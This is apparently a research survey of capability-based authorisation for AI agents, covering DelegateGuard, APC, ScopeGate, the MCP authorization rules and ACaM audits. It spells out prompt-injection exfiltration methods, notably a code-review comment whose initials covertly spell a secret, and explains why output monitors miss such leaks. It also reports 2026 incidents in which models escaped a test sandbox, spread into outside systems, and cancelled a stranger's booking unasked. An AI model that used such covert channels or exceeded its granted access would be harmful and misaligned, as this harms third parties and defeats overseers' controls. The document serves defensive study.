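| Wrong label, not covered by the grant | 0 | 45 |
| No right to transmit | 0 | 45 |
| Extra labels | 0 | 0 |
| Extra operation | 0 | 0 |
| Extra depth | 0 | 0 |

Allowing one extra sink for convenience let through all 15 attempts to send data out and all 15 attempts to widen rights. The attempts to widen rights worked because the parent now had the outside address and could legitimately pass it on. Only the 15 attempts to use a cancelled right still failed. Most of the other mistakes either had no effect or stopped the work, and an operator would soon notice a stoppage.

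Surprisingly, a broader purpose blocked every legitimate transfer. This may be because DelegateGuard compares the start of two strings to decide whether one purpose falls within another, so a name that sounds broader to a person may not match. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing rights requires a way to tell which scope is narrower, and that this differs between domains. Purposes in ordinary language often lack the obvious order that sets of sinks have. For example, "prepare the contract for the client" might or might not include "summarise the contract". The agent also supplies the stated purpose itself, as it does the declared intent in AgentCap, so most of the protection comes from the labels and sinks.

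### Why a public sink leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks follow from the kind of check the monitor uses. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of capabilities, without considering what a message contains or how much information it carries. If such a monitor permits a sink that outsiders can observe, some run will deliver secret content through that sink with the monitor's approval.

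The proof uses two messages that differ only in their text. Because the sink is authorised, the monitor approves some harmless message to it. The second message contains a secret instead of the harmless text. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on the text, so the monitor approves this message too, and anyone watching the sink can read the secret.

Suppose a worker has read a confidential report of a flaw in a program's authentication module. Its task is to post a public comment on an unrelated change. A planted instruction tells it to make the first letters of its suggestions spell the module's name, and it posts this:

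> Add a test. Use a constant. Tidy the imports. Handle the empty case.

The initials spell AUTH. The comment has the correct holder, purpose, operation and sink, and each suggestion might be good advice. The order of the suggestions can also carry information, as the choice of a meeting slot could. Eight suggestions have 40,320 possible orders, enough to identify any line in a 40,000-line program.

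The proposition requires both messages to have the same labels, so it applies when the grant allows secret data at the public sink or when a worker can leave off the secret's label. Tran-Truong and colleagues say that workers can't drop labels, but in their tests of adaptive attacks the worker declares its own labels. Reliable labels would make the guarantee stronger. An operator could then issue one capability for sending confidential data to internal sinks and another for sending public data to the comment page.

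But any text the worker writes after reading the report may depend on the report, as the AUTH comment does. To prevent the leak reliably, software would have to label all of that text confidential and block the worker from posting any review unless somebody approved its release. A second worker that had never seen the report could write the comment safely, provided the task didn't require knowledge of the flaw.

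### Rules about combinations of actions

Some misuse of granted rights takes more than one action, such as reading a document and then emailing it to an outsider. Spera's result applies to such combinations. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), records the types of action taken in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. When one agent delegates to another, the set of permitted actions can only shrink and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow.

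Muruaga tested APC by checking whether it would refuse the attacker's call in every InjecAgent case, so the results didn't depend on a model's resistance. APC refused all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when he removed one forbidden pair from the list, so the protection relies heavily on a complete list. Of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% still succeeded, because there was no combination to detect.

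On AgentDojo, APC also compares each action with a prewritten description of the task. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into 609 runs, and 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was of the same type as one the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. APC is not presented as a way to judge whether a permitted action is the right one. It also doesn't keep its record between sessions, so an attacker can have the agent read a document in one session and send it in the next.

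These rules make agents somewhat less useful. With APC, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving actions that needed approval. Some loss is hard to avoid, as the code-review problem shows. A rule against posting publicly after reading anything confidential would prevent the AUTH comment, but it would also prevent every honest comment by the same worker.

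### Checking what a message contains

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with four baselines. The first had no restrictions, and the second allowed any action whose sink was on a fixed list. The third, label-flow control, restricted which labelled data could go to which sink but did not record who held a right or who had passed it on. The fourth, an output monitor, blocked any message containing a marker string planted in the secret. The table gives the results for 26 attacks designed to get around the defences, five benign controls and a set of complete workflows.

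| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Controls blocked, of 5 | Leak rate, full workflows | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Fixed list of sinks | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |

DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list at preventing leaks, but it did better in ten separate tests. In five, a worker tried to use a cancelled right, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the fixed list allowed them all. The list might be enough for an operator whose agents never delegate and whose tasks are short.

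The three leaks under DelegateGuard were again in code review. When the researchers added three more workflows with public sinks, 36 of 84 attacks succeeded, but none succeeded when they treated every legitimate sink as internal.

The output monitor stopped the code-review leaks but also blocked most honest work, because a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract should receive confidential text. Applying the monitor only to public sinks and using DelegateGuard for the rest would probably fix this on the benchmark. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend this combination but leave it for future work. Real secrets also have no marker string for a monitor to detect, and a monitor that searched for phrases from the flaw report would find nothing in the AUTH comment.

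Recognising a reworded secret requires judging meaning, usually with a trained classifier or a language model. A classifier makes some errors, and a language model may judge the same comment differently on two occasions. Planted text might also fool the language model, which is why AgentDojo avoids model judges. DelegateGuard's test gives the same answer for the same grant and action, whatever the text says.

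Even a good classifier would make many mistakes at scale. Suppose it catches 95% of leaks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless comments, and 10 of every 10,000 comments contain a leak. For every 10,000 comments, it would stop nine or ten leaks and about 100 harmless comments. An attacker who could keep trying, with a 5% chance each time, would probably get a leak through within 14 attempts.

Some limits on content are still deterministic. For example, the operator could let the worker post only one of 16 standard comments, a choice that reveals at most four bits. Alternatively, a person could approve every public comment. That person would notice a report pasted into a comment, but might well approve four sensible suggestions without checking whether their first letters spell out a message.

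## Audits of released agent software and reports of incidents

Monitors such as AgentCap and DelegateGuard are research systems. Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks that supply the loop around the model, so their agents' limits depend heavily on what these frameworks check by default.

### Three frameworks and one question

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for code that checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy before the tool acts. He counted a check only if it followed fixed rules and refused the call if anything went wrong. He recorded the exact versions so that anyone can repeat the reading.

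| Software | Versions read | What limits a call by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | the list of tools, and usually the form of the arguments |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | the list of tools |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | a fixed list of actions, and the scope of the Stripe key |

None of the three checks the values by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually confirms that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but a function's return value can't block the call. They can also add a step in which a person approves calls. The Stripe toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and other payment details as the model wrote them. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, which may add its own checks, but its code is not public and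 the audit did not cover it.

Mellafe Zuvic calls the existing limits "capability gating", meaning that they restrict which tools the model can call. These limits don't give the agent an unforgeable right to a particular resource. The list of tools works a little like a kernel's table of capabilities, since the model can only name an entry and the software rejects names that aren't on the list. But the entry for "change payout account" covers every account, and the tool runs with the application's credentials, so naming an account is enough to send money to it. Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file in the same way, by using its own permissions to write to a file that a user had named.

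In a demonstration using a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex.

Whether this is a fault in the frameworks is debatable. LangChain's developers can't know which accounts a shop trusts, so someone at the shop has to write that policy. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that these are documented design choices and does not report them as vulnerabilities. Still, a framework could block a payment tool until someone supplied a policy, and none of these did.

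The audit is one person's reading of three products, and later versions may differ. But it is consistent with Dantuluri and Sundi's finding that such frameworks don't narrow sub-agents' rights by default.

### How often models attempt the forbidden call

The missing check would matter less if models rarely wrote harmful calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises his own companion benchmark of 27 models, in which planted instructions present the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at 18.9%.

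These figures measure attempts rather than breaches, since the tests ran in a sandbox that let no real money or secrets out. A trial also counted if the model revealed a planted marker. The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but some flagships had high rates too. The comparison has no confidence interval. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by price and suitability for heavy use, so the figures don't show which models companies run.

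In separate tests, he compared this wording with a crude instruction to do the same thing.

| Model | Attempts, crude wording | Attempts, worded as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Gemma's result is another reason to distrust a result of zero from a single stock attack. Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, shows that the better-disguised attack is not always more successful. Its Spanish result may reflect real resistance, or the model may have failed to produce valid tool calls, because it ran in a compressed form and had to write them as plain text.

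### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The operator's policy covers the tool.
- Every restricted argument, such as an account number, is on a list of permitted values.
- Any amount of money is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
- The call carries an identifier that prevents the same payment from going through twice, if the policy requires one.

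If an error occurs during the check, ScopeGate refuses the call. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even when an operator prepares it in advance. Progent would break this rule because a model writes its first policy.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of 48 unauthorised calls, including altered spellings and odd numbers | 0 allowed |
| 40 attempts by a model that saw each reason for refusal | 0 of 29 unauthorised calls allowed |
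| 10 legitimate calls | 0 refused |

In the second test, another nine attempts were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate also refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. In simulated payment tasks, three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused those as well.

The fixed list helped find a bug during development. An early version of ScopeGate checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. One test used NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. Any size comparison with NaN is false, so the call went through. The current version requires the amount to be a real number within the range.

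The zeros are weak evidence about other kinds of attack, because Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 calls himself and the adaptive attacker was a single model with a small budget. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely blocks legitimate calls. Even if the ten were independent, the result would be compatible with ScopeGate wrongly refusing about a quarter of legitimate calls.

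For the plumber's invoice, ScopeGate works like a verified payee list but does not look payees up by name. Another payee on the list could therefore still get a forged invoice paid, up to the ceiling.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

A framework may leave the decision to the server that provides the tool. Many such servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AgentCap wraps. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next.

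Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server reached over the web should follow its rules if it supports authorisation. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output should not follow them and should instead take its credentials from its environment. Those credentials are a form of ambient authority, since the server has them whatever the task is.

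The rules for web servers use OAuth tokens. When an agent's software contacts a server without a token, the server refuses the request and can name the scopes it requires. The software then sends the user to a login page, receives a token and attaches it to every request. The server must confirm that the token was meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the token on to another service and requires it to obtain a separate token for that service. This matters because a single deployment may connect several services and organisations (Tabata, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026).

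These are bearer tokens, so a copied one works until it expires. The specification requires secure storage and recommends short lifetimes. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) plan to finish work on a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a private key. This guards only against theft, as does AgentCap's binding of tokens to agents.

Scopes tend to accumulate. Suppose an agent has a token for reading files and then needs to save a report. The server replies that writing requires another scope. The agent's software should then request a new token that covers both the scopes it asked for before and the new one. If Sₙ is the set of scopes requested after n such steps and Rₙ₊₁ is what the next operation needs, then:

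Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Rₙ₊₁

The sets can therefore grow but never shrink (S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ …), whereas in Gallo's scheme each set contains the next. The scopes accumulate because otherwise the new token might lack a permission the agent still needs. But after saving the report, the agent can keep writing files for as long as its token lasts, and PORTICO was built to remove this lingering authority.

The authorisation rules also do not require checking the values in a call against the user's request. A server may work out the necessary scopes from the arguments, so a bank could require an extra scope for payments above £500, though the rules do not oblige it to. Even then, a scope for payments up to £500 would still allow a payment to a thief within that limit.

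The specification's "Confused Deputy Problem" rule covers only servers that act as go-betweens for another company's service and use one fixed identity for all their clients. An attacker could exploit that shared identity to get a token without the user's consent, so the server must ask the user to approve each newly registered client. The rule doesn't address a model that follows a planted instruction while using a properly issued token.

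Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledge that the protocol's authorisation assumes a person will approve access in a browser. But agents increasingly run in the cloud while the user is away, or hand work to sub-agents that should have fewer rights. The current version gives servers no standard way to recognise such agents, though the roadmap includes work on agent identity and delegation.

### What the code of 43 agents permits

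A permission screen shows what a tool is supposed to do, but the tool's code may do more. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as fetching the weather but also reads a credentials file and sends it to an outside server. The model chooses tools by their descriptions and never sees the code. Earlier studies cited in the paper found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of the MCP tools examined.

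ACaM (Automated Capability Modeling) analyses an agent's source code before anyone runs it. By "capability" Santra and colleagues mean what the code is able to do, not an access right. The analysis resembles the access graph, with data added:

1. It finds the agent's tools and the places where data can enter or leave them, such as files, network connections and shared memory.
2. It labels the data in each place as public, internal or secret, and follows it through the code.
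3. A language model answers questions the code's structure doesn't settle, such as whether a condition is a check on the user's privileges. It can't overrule anything the analysis has already established.
4. A search lists the paths from a secret to an outside server, or from untrusted text to a dangerous operation.

The search assumes that the model may call any tool in any order, so it can find leaks that involve several tools. For example, one tool might store a login token in shared memory, and another might upload that memory as "preferences".

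To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 24 agents by hand, including 14 copies in which they had planted leaks. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 for reconstructing the planted leaks, compared with 0.903 for the best language model working alone. The models usually identified where a secret started and ended up, but the steps they gave in between were wrong or incomplete in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM.

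Santra and colleagues then analysed 43 unmodified agents from public repositories, with about six tools each on average.

| Type of path | Number found |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text can reach the model | 1,692 |
| Untrusted input can lead to running code | 107 |
| Database queries can exceed their intended limits | 64 |
| Secrets can reach an outside destination | 16 |
| One user can reach another's data | 15 |
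| Other | 26 |

The first row accounts for 88% of the total, but it measures exposure more than error. Any agent that reads web pages has such paths, and ACaM counts them even if the code tries to clean the text first. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 paths involving code execution or secrets exist in the code. A language model verified the rest, which is weaker evidence.

For ten of the more serious findings, the researchers built working attacks and ran them on their own machines with synthetic data. Six let the attacker run code or have the agent run it. In two of these six, the code runs when the agent starts, before the model makes any decision, but the attacker must already be able to write to a file the agent loads. All ten attacks succeeded with a small model that had little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the blunt versions but not more subtly worded ones.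 The researchers did not test stronger models, which might resist some of the attacks that depend on persuasion but could not stop attacks that take effect before the model is called.

Capabilities would not remove these faults, but putting the code an agent runs in a separate compartment could limit the damage. Capabilities would help less with the weather tool if it legitimately needed both the credentials and the network.

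ACaM can also miss things because it covers only Python, can't analyze what happens inside remote services, and often can't determine which file a program will open if the program builds the file's name as it runs.

### Three incidents from 2026

The audits identify possible failures, and incident reports describe actual ones, though not always which control failed. An agent may access something it shouldn't for any of four reasons: someone granted the access, perhaps by mistake; no one revoked it when it was no longer needed; nothing checked the request; or the software meant to enforce the limit had a flaw.

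The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, summarises several incidents from that summer (CoSAI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed two of them, and the broadcaster ABC Australia reported a third.

| Incident | What allowed the access | Would an unforgeable right have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models leave a test environment | a flaw in software | no, if the flaw was in the enforcing software |
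| The same models spread inside Hugging Face | credentials left standing | probably, by limiting how far they got |
| Anthropic's models reach outside systems during tests | access granted by mistake | only if network access had required a deliberate grant |
| A personal agent cancels a stranger's gym booking | no check on whose booking it was | yes, if the gym's server had required one |

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CoSAI, they escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. If that software was part of the boundary, it belonged to the trusted computing base, like the loader that leaked capabilities on the Morello boards, and stricter rights for the models would not have helped.

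Inside Hugging Face, a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse. Both were strings that worked for anyone who had them, and they remained valid after the task they were created for. Rights that expired with the task and worked only for a particular holder would have been harder to reuse, unless the attacker had also taken control of the holder. CoSAI's summary does not make clear whether the first entry into Hugging Face relied on a flaw or on access that was too broad.

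Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the tests had been misconfigured. In one test, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. CoSAI classes this as a containment failure, but notes that in most of the incidents it lists, the agent used network access that somebody had given it, on purpose or by accident, and did not break out of anything. If that happened here, the enforcing software worked as configured.

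An unforgeable right can't correct a mistaken grant, as DelegateGuard's test with one extra sink showed. But when programs have network access by default, an administrator who forgets to block one leaves its access open, and requiring a capability for the network would keep it closed until someone issued one. Neither account describes the error in enough detail to show whether this difference would have prevented the incidents.

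Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, and the affected organisations had not detected them. A monitor logs the forbidden calls it blocks, but access that the configuration permits looks like ordinary work.

The clearest case for capabilities is an incident in which a user's agent, built on Claude, cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked while booking a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, and the service did not check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. CoSAI points out that no sandbox would have stopped this, because the agent never left the system it was allowed to use. A monitor that checked only whether the agent could call the cancellation function might also have approved the call.

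If the service had issued a separate capability for each reservation to the person who made it, and required that capability to cancel, the agent would have lacked the capability needed to cancel the stranger's reservation. Only the gym or its software supplier could make that change to the service. If the service offered booking and cancelling as separate rights, the user could have withheld the right to cancel, since the agent's task was to book.
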